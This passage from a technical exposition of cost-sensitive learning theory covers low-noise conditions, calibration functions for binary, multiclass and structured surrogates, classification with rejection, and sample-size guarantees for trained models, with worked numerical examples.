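We split the wrong decisions at a level t, with D again standing for the excess cost at an input.

Those that cost less than t contribute at most tp to the excess cost, and the low-noise condition limits this to ct·r^ρ. For those that cost t or more, we use the fact that ψ(v)/v never decreases as v grows. It gives ψ(D)/D ≥ ψ(t)/t, or

D ≤ [t/ψ(t)]·ψ(D).

The proof of the population bound showed that the average of ψ(D) is at most u, so these decisions contribute at most [t/ψ(t)]·u. Together,

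r ≤ ct·r^ρ + [t/ψ(t)]·u.

Now choose t = r^(1−ρ)/(2c), which makes the first term r/2. The second term must then be at least r/2, and rearranging gives the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues:

c·r^ρ·ψ(r^(1−ρ)/(2c)) ≤ u.

If ψ(ε) ≥ kε^s, the left-hand side is at least a constant times r^ρ·r^(s(1−ρ)). The exponent has fallen from s to

s − ρ(s−1).

The excess cost is therefore at most a constant times u^(1/(s−ρ(s−1))). The table below shows this power of u for u = 0.0001, without the constant.

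| ρ | b | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.002 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The hinge loss has s = 1 and gains nothing in this step because its bound is already linear. Having few close calls can still speed up learning from a sample with this loss.

### What the constants do to the gain

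Suppose four in five inputs have η spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and the rest have η = 0.9. With α = 0.1, the probability that η lies within t of the threshold is at most 8t, so b = 1, ρ = 1/2 and c = 2√8 ≈ 5.7. For the Brier score, the theorem gives r ≤ (4cu)^(2/3), which is about 0.017 for u = 0.0001. This is worse than the bound of 0.01 that holds without any condition.

The factor of 4 comes from splitting the decisions, and we can avoid it. For any convex ψ, the argument at the start of this section gives u ≥ p·ψ(r/p). The right-hand side never increases with p, so we can replace p by its upper limit:

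u ≥ c·r^ρ·ψ(r^(1−ρ)/c).

The 2 no longer appears inside ψ. Mao and colleagues obtained the same improvement for power laws and equal costs in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*. In the example, the limit becomes (cu)^(2/3) ≈ 0.0068.

This limit is close to the best possible for this population. Suppose a model estimates η perfectly except where η is within 0.0335 of the threshold of 0.1, and its estimates there are just on the wrong side of the threshold. Its excess Brier score is about 0.0001 and its excess cost is about 0.0045. Narrowing the band shrinks the excess cost like the 2/3 power of the excess Brier score, so the exponent can't be improved either.

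Under Massart's condition the constants are simpler. Every wrong decision costs at least h, so the monotone ratio gives

r ≤ [h/ψ(h)]·u

for any calibrated loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* also notes that such linear bounds can hold for convex losses. Zhong states a linear bound of this kind for equal costs, but only for an excess surrogate risk below a certain level. In the notation used here, that level is ψ(h). Above it the linear bound is still valid, but the ordinary one is tighter. For the Brier score with h = 0.05, the two limits are 20u and √u, which meet at u = 0.0025.

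### The same data at different cost ratios

A close call is an input with η near α. With equal costs, α = 0.5, so the close calls are the inputs whose labels are hardest to predict. In the running example, α = 0.1. An input with η = 0.5 still has the least predictable label possible, but the decision is easy because 0.5 is far above 0.1. An input with η = 0.1 is a close call, even though its label is negative nine times out of ten.

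The noise exponent therefore depends on both the population and the cost ratio. For example, we can apply three thresholds to the estimates of a single model that has an excess Brier score of 0.0001 on the population just described.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | α | Distance from α to the nearest η | ρ | Limit on the excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.0003 |
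| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.0068 |

Without the low-noise condition, the limit is 0.01 in every row. The data are easy when the costs are equal and much harder when a miss is nine times as bad. Other populations have the opposite pattern. If η is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, it is always at least 0.3 away from α = 0.1, but equal costs put the threshold at 0.5, in the middle of the range.

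A noise exponent that someone has established for the error rate thus can't simply be reused after the costs change.

### Scott's version for example-dependent costs

When each case has its own cost, the condition requires that the two expected costs be nearly equal in few cases. In the charity example, this means that few people have an expected donation near $0.32, the price of a mailing. The three invented people in the earlier table have expected donations of $0.75, $0.20 and $1.00, so the closest is $0.12 away. If a mailing cost $0.70, the closest would be $0.05 away.

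In the 2011 paper on such costs, Scott assumes the second form of the condition and combines Bartlett and colleagues' argument with the earlier bounds for variable costs. The exponent is again s − ρ(s−1) if large deviations from the expected donation are as rare as under a normal distribution and the excess surrogate risk is below some constant.

For the heavier, power-law tails considered earlier, with β > 1, Scott's exponent is

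s + (β−1)(s−1) − ρβ(s−1).

With s = 2 and β = 2, this is 3 − 2ρ, so the bound is a cube root at ρ = 0, a square root at ρ = 1/2 and linear at ρ = 1. The formula comes from applying the rule derived above to Scott's earlier exponent for these tails. Using the corrected exponent, s, instead gives s − ρ(s−1) for every β > 1.

Fixed costs are the special case in which Z is 0 or 1 and the threshold is α. (Scott's description of this case swaps the costs of the two mistakes.)

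### Why ρ is hard to verify

The condition concerns η, but the data contain only labels. At a single input with η near 0.1, we would need about 3,500 labels to estimate η to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. In most datasets each input occurs once, so any estimate of η relies on assumptions about how it varies between inputs.

Counting how many of a model's own estimates lie near α does not show how many inputs have η near α. In the population above, 26% of cases are positive. A model that assigns 0.26 to every case is calibrated, and none of its estimates is within 0.15 of the threshold 0.1, even though 8% of the inputs have η within 0.01 of that threshold. ρ is also hard to estimate from any finite sample, because it describes what happens as t tends to zero and the sample contains little information about very small t.

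Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, asked whether an efficient test can replace such an assumption. Their algorithm either rejects the training set or returns a classifier with a certificate that its error is nearly optimal. If the assumptions hold, it must, with high probability, not reject the set. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for normally distributed inputs and labels that follow a linear boundary through the origin, where each label is flipped with probability at most some constant less than 1/2. They also showed, under standard hardness assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if that probability can reach 1/2, because some datasets with a learnable pattern can't be efficiently distinguished from datasets whose labels are coin tosses.

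Acceptance provides a guarantee about the classifier's error rate, but it does not certify that the noise condition holds or account for unequal costs. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies linear boundaries that need not pass through the origin.

*Beyond Tsybakov* (Mohri and Zhong, 2025) uses a weaker condition, which counts a close call only if some model in the class under consideration gets it wrong. The derivation above still works and gives the same exponents, because it uses the first form only to limit the number of mistakes on close calls. The weaker condition helps if every model in the class decides most close calls correctly. For the class of all measurable functions, it helps only in how it treats ties, since that class contains a function that is wrong on every other close call. It is no easier to verify, because it still depends on η.

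Without evidence for ρ, the only numerical guarantee is the ordinary one, which is 0.01 in the Brier example. The excess cost will be smaller if close calls are rare. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this improvement requires no knowledge of the exponent, so training doesn't have to change to obtain it. Tsybakov calls it "not always realistic" to assume that the exponent is known, and constructs classifiers that adapt to it automatically.

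A conditional guarantee can also avoid the exponent altogether. Suppose that at most a share q of inputs has η within t of the threshold. Splitting the wrong decisions at t, as before, gives

r ≤ qt + [t/ψ(t)]·u.

This requires the probability that a case falls within one chosen distance of the threshold, and a domain expert may be able to defend a value for it. If at most 2% of cases are within 0.05 of the threshold and the excess Brier score is 0.0001, the excess cost is at most 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003.

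## Extending the bound to more than two decisions

With two decisions, a single probability η describes each input, and a single threshold α determines which decision is right. Many problems have more options. For example, a clinic can discharge a patient, monitor them or operate, and a photo tagger can attach any subset of its tags.

Suppose there are K possible labels and N decisions, and let c(d, y) be the cost of decision d when the true label is y. At a fixed input, let q = (q₁, …, q_K) be the probabilities of the labels. The expected cost of decision d is

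m_d = q₁c(d, 1) + … + q_K c(d, K),

and its excess cost is m_d minus the lowest expected cost of any decision. The model outputs a vector of scores, and a fixed rule, called the link, turns this vector into a decision.

Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, define the calibration function for any such cost matrix:

μ(ε) = the smallest conditional excess surrogate risk, over all q and all score vectors whose decision has an excess cost of at least ε.

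This is the function μ from Steinwart's theory, but we now have to search over distributions of labels and vectors of scores. Jensen's inequality again turns the biconjugate ψ of μ into a bound on population averages.

### A clinic with three decisions

The following cost matrix contains the running example in its corners. Missing a cancer costs 0.9, and operating on a healthy patient costs 0.1.

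| Decision | Healthy | Benign growth | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Monitor | 0.02 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Operate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose a patient has cancer with probability 0.1 and a benign growth with probability 0. Discharging and operating both have an expected cost of 0.09. In the binary problem, this probability of cancer is the threshold, where both decisions are optimal and H(α) = 0. When monitoring is also an option, it has an expected cost of 0.048, so discharging and operating each exceed the lowest expected cost by 0.042.

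The binary calculation also relied on the fact that a mistake costing ε can occur at only two probabilities, α + ε and α − ε. Here, discharging costs 0.05 more than monitoring whenever 0.22 × P(benign) + 0.62 × P(cancer) = 0.07. This equation holds along a line of distributions, from an 11% chance of cancer and no chance of a benign growth to a 32% chance of a benign growth and no chance of cancer.

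We also can't encode this matrix by giving each label a weight, as we did with 1−α and α. The cancer label would have only one weight, but discharging a patient with cancer costs three times as much as monitoring them.

### Comparing two decisions at a time

*Cost-Sensitive Multiclass Classification Risk Bounds* (Ávila Pires, Szepesvári and Ghavamzadeh, 2013) builds the costs into the surrogate differently. Each decision d has a score s_d, the scores add up to zero, and the highest score wins. When the true label is y, the loss is the sum over all decisions of c(d, y)·φ(−s_d), where φ is a convex margin loss. The conditional risk is therefore the sum of m_d·φ(−s_d), which penalises high scores for decisions with high expected costs. With two decisions, the surrogate is the cost-weighted margin loss of the earlier sections.

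Ávila Pires and Szepesvári restate the 2013 bound for equal costs, where m_d = 1 − q_d. Let i be the most probable class and j a class whose probability is lower by ε. The surrogate excess of choosing j is at least the smallest value, over all θ ≥ 0, of

(m_i + m_j)·φ(−θ) − inf_u [m_i·φ(−θ−u) + m_j·φ(−θ+u)].

The expression measures how much the risk can fall when only the scores of i and j change, starting from a tie between them for the highest score, θ. Because the scores add up to zero, θ can't be negative.

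For the hinge, squared and exponential losses, the expression is smallest at θ = 0, because a higher θ only multiplies it by 1+θ, (1+θ)² or e^θ, respectively. At θ = 0 it equals W·ψ₀(ε/W) with W = m_i + m_j, the formula we derived for example-dependent costs.

With two classes and equal costs, W = 1. With three classes and q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), W = 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. For the squared loss, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.1²/1.3 ≈ 0.0077 for choosing the second class. Minimising the risk directly gives 0.0081. The binary function would give 0.01, which is too high for a lower bound. Since W is always below 2, ε²/2 is a valid lower bound for any number of classes.

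For some losses, a tie at θ > 0 is worse than a tie at zero. One example is the hinge loss with an extra bend, where a score s on a wrong class incurs a loss of max(0, 1+s) + max(0, s−½). With two classes, this loss is calibrated, and its calibration function is ε/2 for ε up to 1/3 and steeper beyond that. With three classes and class probabilities q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the scores that minimize the expected loss are (½, ½, −1), so two classes with different probabilities tie. This tie at the bend needs a third score, because the scores must sum to zero and two scores alone can tie only at zero. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári report that the loss is not calibrated with three classes.

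The multiclass support vector machine of Crammer and Singer, which applies the hinge to the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score, is also unreliable unless some class has probability at least 1/2. At q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the scores that minimize its expected loss are all equal, so they don't identify the most probable class.

The 2016 paper turns the comparison of two classes into a general method for equal costs. The first step is to show that, in the worst case, the best class and the chosen class tie for the highest score. The next is to hold all other scores fixed and treat the two classes as a binary problem whose probabilities need not add up to 1. If the result is at least the binary calibration function of the gap q_i − q_j, that function is valid for any number of classes. This method gives calibration functions for multiclass logistic regression and for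 one-versus-all, which trains a yes-or-no classifier for each class.

For one-versus-all, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, showed that the exact calibration function for the squared, logistic and exponential losses is twice the binary one. With the squared loss, the best score for a class d with probability q_d is 2q_d − 1, so the best scores of two classes whose probabilities differ by ε are 2ε apart. To make them tie, each score has to move by ε, which adds ε² to the surrogate risk for each class, or 2ε² in total.

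### A quadratic surrogate and the number of outcomes

Osokin and colleagues train a model to predict the costs themselves. They assume that the decisions are the same as the labels, k in total. The quadratic surrogate for a true label y is

(1/2k) × the sum over all d of (f_d + c(d, y))²,

and the highest score wins. The best score for d is −m_d, so the conditional excess is 1/2k times the sum of (f_d + m_d)².

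A lower bound takes only a few lines. Suppose the model chooses j although i is better by at least ε, so that f_j ≥ f_i and m_j − m_i ≥ ε. The errors f_j + m_j and f_i + m_i then differ by at least ε. The squares of two numbers that differ by ε add up to at least ε²/2, and therefore

μ(ε) ≥ ε²/(4k).

For the clinic, this is ε²/12. With equal costs, the bound is exact because two labels with probabilities ½ + ε/2 and ½ − ε/2 attain it.

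The factor k matters when the output has many parts. A tagger with T = 20 binary tags has k = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible outputs. We can set the cost to 1 for any output with a wrong tag, or to the share of tags that are wrong, which is called the Hamming loss. The table shows how small the surrogate excess must be to guarantee an excess cost below 0.1.

| Cost | Scores | μ(ε) | Surrogate excess needed for ε = 0.1 |
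|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | unrestricted | ε²/(4k) | 0.0000000024 |
| Hamming | unrestricted | between ε²/(4k) and ε²/(2k) | at most 0.0000000048 |
| Hamming | a sum of one term per tag | ε²/(8T) | 0.00006 |

Structure in the cost therefore helps only if the scores share it. If all the scores can vary independently, changing two out of a million can rank a wrong output above the right one. If each output's score is a sum over its tags, changing the term for one tag changes all the scores, which raises the surrogate risk far more.

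Multiplying the surrogate by k would remove the factor 1/k, so we can conclude little from the constants alone. Osokin and colleagues therefore also account for how fast stochastic gradient descent, a standard training algorithm, reduces the surrogate risk. In their guarantees, the number of steps required still grows exponentially with T for the all-or-nothing cost, but only polynomially for the Hamming loss with restricted scores.

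They also show that an inconsistent surrogate can be preferable. Suppose the outputs fall into b large blocks, and a mistake costs 1 if it crosses blocks and 0.4 if it stays within one. If the scores are equal within each block, μ(ε) is zero up to ε = 0.2, so training can't guarantee an excess below 0.2, even relative to the best decision that such scores allow. Above 0.2, μ depends on b instead of k and can be exponentially larger than it is for the consistent surrogate. If an excess of 0.2 is acceptable, the inconsistent surrogate may reach it much sooner.

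### An exact formula for smooth losses

We can also leave the costs out of training, as we did in the binary case by moving the cut-off. The model estimates the probabilities of the labels, and the link picks the decision with the lowest estimated expected cost. We can then use the same trained model with any cost matrix for those labels.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues analyse smooth surrogates of this kind. The conditional excess at an estimate p is the height of a convex function h at q above its tangent at p. This height is called a Bregman divergence, and it extends to several labels the tangent construction that Reid and Williamson used for two. The exact calibration function is

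μ(ε) = the smallest divergence between a distribution q at which some decision d costs at least ε too much and an estimate p at which the link chooses d.

For the clinic, the conditional excess of the squared error is the sum of (p_y − q_y)² over the three labels. Discharging instead of monitoring changes the cost by −0.02, 0.2 and 0.6 for the three labels. Both p and q add up to 1, so we can subtract the mean, 0.26, from each change, which leaves −0.28, −0.06 and 0.34. Their squares add up to 0.198. If the model discharges a patient when monitoring would cost ε less, the excess of the squared error is at least ε²/0.198 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

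| Pair of decisions | Sum of squares | Can both be the best decision at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge, monitor | 0.198 | yes |
| Monitor, operate | 0.102 | yes |
| Discharge, operate | 0.560 | no |

The smallest lower bound in the table is ε²/0.560, for confusing discharging with operating. But wherever these two decisions cost the same, monitoring is cheaper by at least 0.042. A small error in the estimate therefore can't move the model from one to the other, and the exact calibration function is ε²/0.198 for ε up to 0.1. With this function, an excess squared error of 0.01 limits the average excess cost to 0.044, compared with 0.075 using ε²/0.560. Nowak-Vila and colleagues derive a formula of this type for quadratic surrogates in general. For small ε, the formula depends only on pairs of decisions that can tie for the best.

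When the exact minimum is hard to find, they offer a simpler bound. Suppose the divergence is at least ‖q − p‖²/(2β) for some norm and some β > 0, and that no decision's vector of costs has a (dual) norm above C. A mistake that costs ε requires 2C‖q − p‖ ≥ ε, and hence

μ(ε) ≥ ε²/(8C²β).

This bound can be very loose. For the clinic with the log loss, β = 1 and C = 0.9, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees only that the excess cost is at most 0.25. The bound uses the size of the costs, but only differences in cost between decisions affect the excess cost. In this matrix, the difference in cost between any two decisions varies by at most 1 across labels. Using that fact instead gives μ(ε) ≥ 2ε² and lowers the limit to 0.071, the same as for the log loss with two labels.

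If h is twice differentiable, μ(ε) is at most a constant times ε² near zero, so the bound on excess cost-sensitive risk shrinks no faster than the square root of the excess surrogate risk. The bound still improves for populations with few close calls, where a close call now means a small gap in expected cost between the best decision and the next best.

Whether a surrogate is calibrated can depend on the link. Conditional random fields, a standard model for labelling sequences, usually output the single most probable sequence. Nowak-Vila and colleagues point out that this rule is generally not calibrated for any specific cost. The same trained model is calibrated for costs that depend only on neighbouring labels if it instead outputs the sequence with the lowest estimated expected cost.

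### Smooth losses with a linear bound

To build their convex smooth losses with a linear bound, Cao and colleagues start from a Fenchel–Young loss, which one derives from a convex function Ω of the label probabilities. With one score θ_y per label, the loss is

Ω∗(θ) + Ω(e_y) − θ_y,

where e_y gives label y probability 1, and Ω∗(θ) is the largest value of θ·p − Ω(p) over all p. If Ω is the negative entropy, this is the loss of multiclass logistic regression.

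Cao and colleagues add the target problem to Ω. They replace Ω(p) by Ω(p) minus the lowest expected cost that any decision can achieve under p. In the loss, Ω∗(θ) then becomes

the minimum over π of Ω∗(θ + π₁c₁ + … + π_N c_N),

where c_d is the vector of costs of decision d, and the weights π_d are nonnegative and add up to 1. This operation is called an infimal convolution, hence the name convolutional Fenchel–Young loss. The link chooses the decision with the largest weight.

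The linear bound follows from an exact decomposition. At any input, the conditional surrogate excess equals

(the excess of the original loss at the shifted scores) + (the sum of π_d × the excess cost of d).

The original loss's excess is never negative, so we can drop it. In the sum, we keep only the term for the chosen decision. The largest of N weights is at least 1/N, and therefore

excess cost ≤ N × excess surrogate risk.

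The link matters because a different rule might choose a decision with weight zero, about which the decomposition tells us nothing.

With three classes, equal costs, the negative entropy, and scores of 0.3, 0 and −0.5, the minimising weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so the link chooses the first class. At this input, the excess error is at most 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5 times the surrogate excess, not 3 times. For this loss, the largest score always gets the largest weight, so prediction takes no more computation than usual. In the clinic example, the scores belong to labels rather than decisions, so we have to compute the weights.

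For the tagger, N is about a million, which would make the bound useless. But the cost vectors for the Hamming loss lie in a space of only 20 dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem at most 21 of them need positive weight. Choosing the weights this way reduces the factor to 21. If the link instead picks each decision d at random with probability π_d, the expected excess cost is at most the surrogate excess, with no factor.

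The square-root limit of Frongillo and Waggoner does not rule out such losses, because it requires strong convexity, which they lack. Subtracting the lowest expected cost puts a corner in Ω wherever two decisions tie, which makes the surrogate risk flat, as it is for the rounded hinge. At q ≈ (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), for example, the scores (0.3, 0, −0.5) and (0, 0.3, −0.5) are both optimal. The corner is also why the quadratic ceiling of Nowak-Vila and colleagues does not apply.

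Cao and colleagues also show that the new losses provide consistent estimates of the label probabilities. Others had conjectured that no surrogate could both provide such estimates and have a linear bound.

### Rejection as a set of binary problems

Some problems with several decisions split into binary cost-sensitive problems, so the earlier formulas apply directly. One example is classification with a reject option, where the classifier can pass a case to a human at a fixed cost κ < 1/2, a wrong prediction costs 1, and a correct one costs 0. The best rule, Chow's rule, predicts class y if its probability q_y exceeds 1 − κ and rejects the case if no class is that probable.

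Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, observe that this rule doesn't need the probabilities themselves, only the answer to a yes-or-no question for each class. They train one binary classifier per class with cost parameter α = 1 − κ. With a score g_y for each class and a margin loss φ, the surrogate is

κφ(g_y) + (1−κ) × the sum of φ(−g_z) over all classes z other than the true class y.

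Any margin loss calibrated for equal costs works, including the hinge loss, which can't be used to estimate probabilities. With two labels and κ = 0.1, one classifier predicts whether η is above 0.9 and the other predicts whether it is below 0.1.

To combine the calibration functions, we first check that the costs add up. The classifier for class y has an expected cost of κq_y if it declines the class and (1−κ)(1−q_y) if it accepts it. If all the classifiers decline, the total is κ, the cost of rejecting. If only class y is accepted, the total is

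κ(1−q_y) + (1−κ)(1−q_y) = 1 − q_y,

the cost of predicting y. If several classifiers accept, at least one of them is wrong, because two classes can't both have a probability above 1/2. We then reject the case.

Now suppose the combined classifier predicts class d when class b would be right. The excess cost is

q_b − q_d = [q_b − (1−κ)] + [(1−κ) − q_d],

the cost of wrongly declining b plus the cost of wrongly accepting d. Every other mistake involves a binary decision that is wrong by at least as much as the combined one. Let ψ be the binary calibration function for α = 1 − κ. Since ψ is convex, a mistake that costs ε has a surrogate excess of at least 2ψ(ε/2) in all cases. Jensen's inequality and inversion then give

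excess cost ≤ 2ψ⁻¹(excess surrogate risk / 2).

The number of classes does not appear in the bound, although the surrogate risk is a sum over all classes and may be harder to reduce when there are many.

For κ = 0.1, α = 0.9. The formula for weighted margin losses doesn't change when we swap α and 1−α, so ψ is the same as in the running example. If the excess surrogate risk is 0.02, the excess cost is at most 2 × 0.0466 ≈ 0.093 with the squared loss and at most 0.02 with the hinge loss.

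### When exact calibration needs too many scores

About 20 scores are enough for a tagger with 20 tags under the Hamming loss, but not under the Jaccard measure, which is common in image segmentation. The Jaccard measure is the number of tags that the prediction and the truth share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the prediction is {cat, sofa} and the truth is {sofa, lamp}, the measure is 1/3 and the loss is 2/3.

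Mingyuan Zhang (2026), in *Exponential Convex Calibration Dimension for the Multi-Label Jaccard Measure*, proved that with s possible tags, every convex surrogate calibrated exactly for this loss needs at least 2^(s−1) scores, and that 2^s − 1 are enough. For 20 tags, the minimum is therefore between 524,288 and 1,048,575 scores. In the proof, Zhang constructs a distribution of labels under which 2^(s−1) + 1 predictions tie for the best. For the F₁ measure, which divides the same overlap by the average size of the two sets, the number of scores needed grows only like s².

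The lower bound applies only if the excess cost has to reach zero. A known surrogate for F₁, which uses s² + 1 scores for s tags (401 for 20 tags), guarantees an excess Jaccard loss of at most 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.17 in the limit. For any fixed tolerance a > 0, a randomised construction needs on the order of s/a² scores, but finding the best prediction from them may still require searching all 2^s sets of tags.

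## Turning the bound into a guarantee for a trained model

The bound from a calibration function depends on the excess surrogate risk, which is unknown in practice because it is the difference between the model's surrogate risk on the whole population and the infimum of that risk over all measurable functions. A guarantee for a trained model therefore also needs an upper bound on the excess surrogate risk.

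### Estimation error and approximation error

Let F be the class of functions that training can produce, such as all linear scores, and let f̂ be the trained model. Write inf_F R_L for the lowest surrogate risk in the class. Then

R_L(f̂) − R_L∗ = [R_L(f̂) − inf_F R_L] + [inf_F R_L − R_L∗].

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from the finite sample and imperfect optimisation. The second is the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the class and does not change with more data.

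If e and a are upper bounds on the two errors, then

R(f̂) − R∗ ≤ ψ⁻¹(e + a) ≤ ψ⁻¹(e) + ψ⁻¹(a).

The second inequality holds because ψ⁻¹ is concave and zero at zero. More data reduces only ψ⁻¹(e).

A standard argument bounds the estimation error. Let R̂_L be the average surrogate loss on the sample, and suppose that f̂ minimises it over F. If g is the function in F with the lowest surrogate risk, then R̂_L(f̂) ≤ R̂_L(g), and so

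R_L(f̂) − R_L(g) ≤ [R_L(f̂) − R̂_L(f̂)] + [R̂_L(g) − R_L(g)].

Each bracket is the difference between a population average and a sample average, so the estimation error is at most twice the largest such difference over the class. For classes of limited complexity, this largest difference typically falls like 1/√n.

Many theorems bound the excess surrogate risk only in expectation over random training samples. Because ψ⁻¹ is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected excess cost is at most ψ⁻¹ of the expected excess surrogate risk.

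### From sample size to excess cost

Wang gives explicit constants for kernel methods, which build a score from similarities to the training examples and measure its complexity by a norm ‖f‖. Training minimises the average weighted loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖f‖². Let B be the largest weight on any example, C the steepest slope of the loss, and K a constant of the kernel, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. For convex losses, the expected excess surrogate risk is at most

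24B²C²K²/(λn) + [R_L(f) − R_L∗] + (λ/2)‖f‖²

for any f in the class. Suppose that the class contains a function f_L with the lowest possible surrogate risk. Setting f = f_L removes the bracket, and the best λ then gives 4√3·BCK‖f_L‖/√n. (Wang's corollary has the larger constant 4√6.)

In the running example with the weighted logistic loss, B = 0.9 and C = 1. If K = 1 and ‖f_L‖ = 2, the bound is 12.5/√n. We convert it into a bound on the excess cost using ν(ε) ≥ ε²/(2w), where w = 0.18 + 0.8ε. The last column assumes that the best function of norm 2 has an approximation error of 0.01.

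| Training examples | Limit on estimation error | Limit on excess cost | Same, with approximation error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0125 | 0.078 | 0.110 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00125 | 0.022 | 0.073 |

Predicting positive for everyone has an excess cost of at most 0.1 and requires no data. Even without approximation error, the guarantee improves on that only at about 400,000 examples. A norm of 2 is also optimistic. It limits scores to between −2 and 2, so η must lie between 0.015 and 0.45. If some inputs have η = 0.99, the norm must be at least 6.8, and the same guarantee needs more than eleven times as many examples.

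The third column falls more slowly than the second because ψ is nearly quadratic for small ε. With a cap M on the total cost weight, inserting a surrogate bound of A/√n into Wang's square-root bound for the logistic and exponential losses gives

√(2MA)·n^(−1/4).

Halving this bound on the excess cost-sensitive risk takes 16 times as much data, while halving the surrogate bound takes only four times as much. If few inputs had class probabilities near the decision threshold, the exponent in the rate would improve from 1/4 to 1/3 when ρ = 1/2.

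### What Wang's rates assume

The rate n^(−1/2) requires the best score function to be as smooth as the functions in the kernel's class. If the best score function has only t square-integrable derivatives, fewer than the a derivatives that the class requires, Wang's rate for the excess surrogate risk is n^(−t/(2a)). For the exponential kernel with ten input variables and t = 1, this is n^(−1/11). Taking the square root gives n^(−1/22) for the excess cost, so halving the bound would take about four million times as much data.

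For bounded losses that are not convex, the best surrogate rate is n^(−1/3). In the convex proof, strong convexity of the penalised risk makes its minimiser stable and gives an estimation term of order 1/(λn). Without convexity, the term is of order 1/√(λn), and balancing it against the penalty gives n^(−1/3). For less smooth targets the exponent is t/(3a), although a sentence after the corollary gives it as 2t/(3a).

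The non-convex losses in Wang's theory have linear calibration functions, so the excess cost also falls like n^(−1/3). In theory, this is faster than the n^(−1/4) rate for the logistic loss. But the result assumes that the class contains a function that minimizes the surrogate risk. No such function exists for Wang's robust versions of the logistic loss, because these losses keep falling as the margin grows, and their risk approaches its lowest value only as the scores go to infinity.

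The hinge loss combines the surrogate rate n^(−1/2) with a linear calibration function. But its best score jumps at the decision boundary, so it meets the assumption only if the inputs have a gap there.

Wang also gives rates for Gaussian kernels that do not assume smoothness. They depend on a geometric noise exponent q, which is larger when little of the avoidable cost lies close to the decision boundary. The excess surrogate risk falls like n^(−q/(2q+1)) for convex losses and n^(−q/(3q+1)) for bounded non-convex ones. The noise condition suits the hinge loss, whose best score is constant on each side of the boundary. Wang states the convex rate for all convex losses with bounded slope, but the best logistic score varies with η everywhere. Because the noise condition does not restrict how η varies far from the boundary, it cannot by itself control the approximation error for the logistic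 loss.

### A linear boundary that no cut-off can reach

With a small model class, the surrogate can also favour the wrong member of the class. Finocchiaro and colleagues constructed a population with two input variables. The label is positive or negative with equal probability, x₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, and x₁ is normally distributed with mean yx₂ and standard deviation x₂. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a positive label are

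−(x₁ − x₂)²/(2x₂²) + (x₁ + x₂)²/(2x₂²) = 2x₁/x₂.

The right decision is positive when 2x₁/x₂ exceeds ln(α/(1−α)), that is, when

x₁ > ½ ln(α/(1−α))·x₂.

(The last line of the published proof omits the factor ½.) The best boundary is therefore a straight line through the origin whose slope depends on α. For α = 0.1, it is x₁ = −1.10x₂.

We now train a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with the unweighted cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. The population distribution stays the same if we flip the signs of both x₁ and the label. This flip turns the margin y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) into y(w₁x₁ − w₂x₂), so the weights (w₁, w₂) and (w₁, −w₂) have the same risk. The risk is strictly convex and has only one minimiser, so w₂ = 0. The trained score is therefore a multiple of x₁, and every cut-off on it gives a vertical boundary. Adding an intercept would not change this, since the same argument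 shows that it is zero.

For α = 0.1, the sloping line has an expected cost of 0.035. The best vertical line, near x₁ = −0.65, has an expected cost of about 0.041 by numerical integration, so its excess cost is about 0.006 even with unlimited data and a perfectly tuned cut-off. Predicting positive for everyone has an expected cost of 0.05.

The failure comes from combining this loss with this class. If we added x₁/x₂ as an input variable, the unweighted model could represent the log-odds exactly, and moving its cut-off would give the right decisions for every α.

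### Which losses find the best boundary

The example proves the first theorem of Finocchiaro and colleagues. The theorem covers any loss for probability estimation that treats the two labels symmetrically, any α other than 1/2 and any cut-off. In every such case, minimising the loss over linear models does not always give the lowest cost a linear model can achieve, even when the best boundary is linear.

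The positive result concerns embeddings, such as the weighted hinge, which are convex, piecewise linear losses built from a cost matrix so that each decision has its own best score. The theorem assumes that some model in the class makes (almost) optimal decisions everywhere, and that the class can approximate its own decisions, meaning that if it contains a score f, it also contains scores that approach the sign of f. It also needs a technical condition that controls the losses of these approximating scores. The best surrogate risk in the class then equals R_L∗, and a sequence of models whose surrogate risk approaches R_L∗ also approaches the lowest cost. For the weighted hinge, ψ(ε) = ε also gives a rate, because the excess cost is at most the estimation error.

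Ordinary linear scores do not satisfy the second assumption. Finocchiaro and colleagues therefore pass them through a function that levels off at −1 and 1, namely 2/(1 + e^(−z)) − 1, which equals tanh(z/2). For scores in this range, the hinge loss is

1 − y·tanh(z/2) = 1 − tanh(yz/2),

the sigmoid-shaped loss from earlier sections, applied to a linear score z. It is no longer convex in the weights of the model. The theorem therefore guarantees good decisions from a global minimum that training may fail to find.

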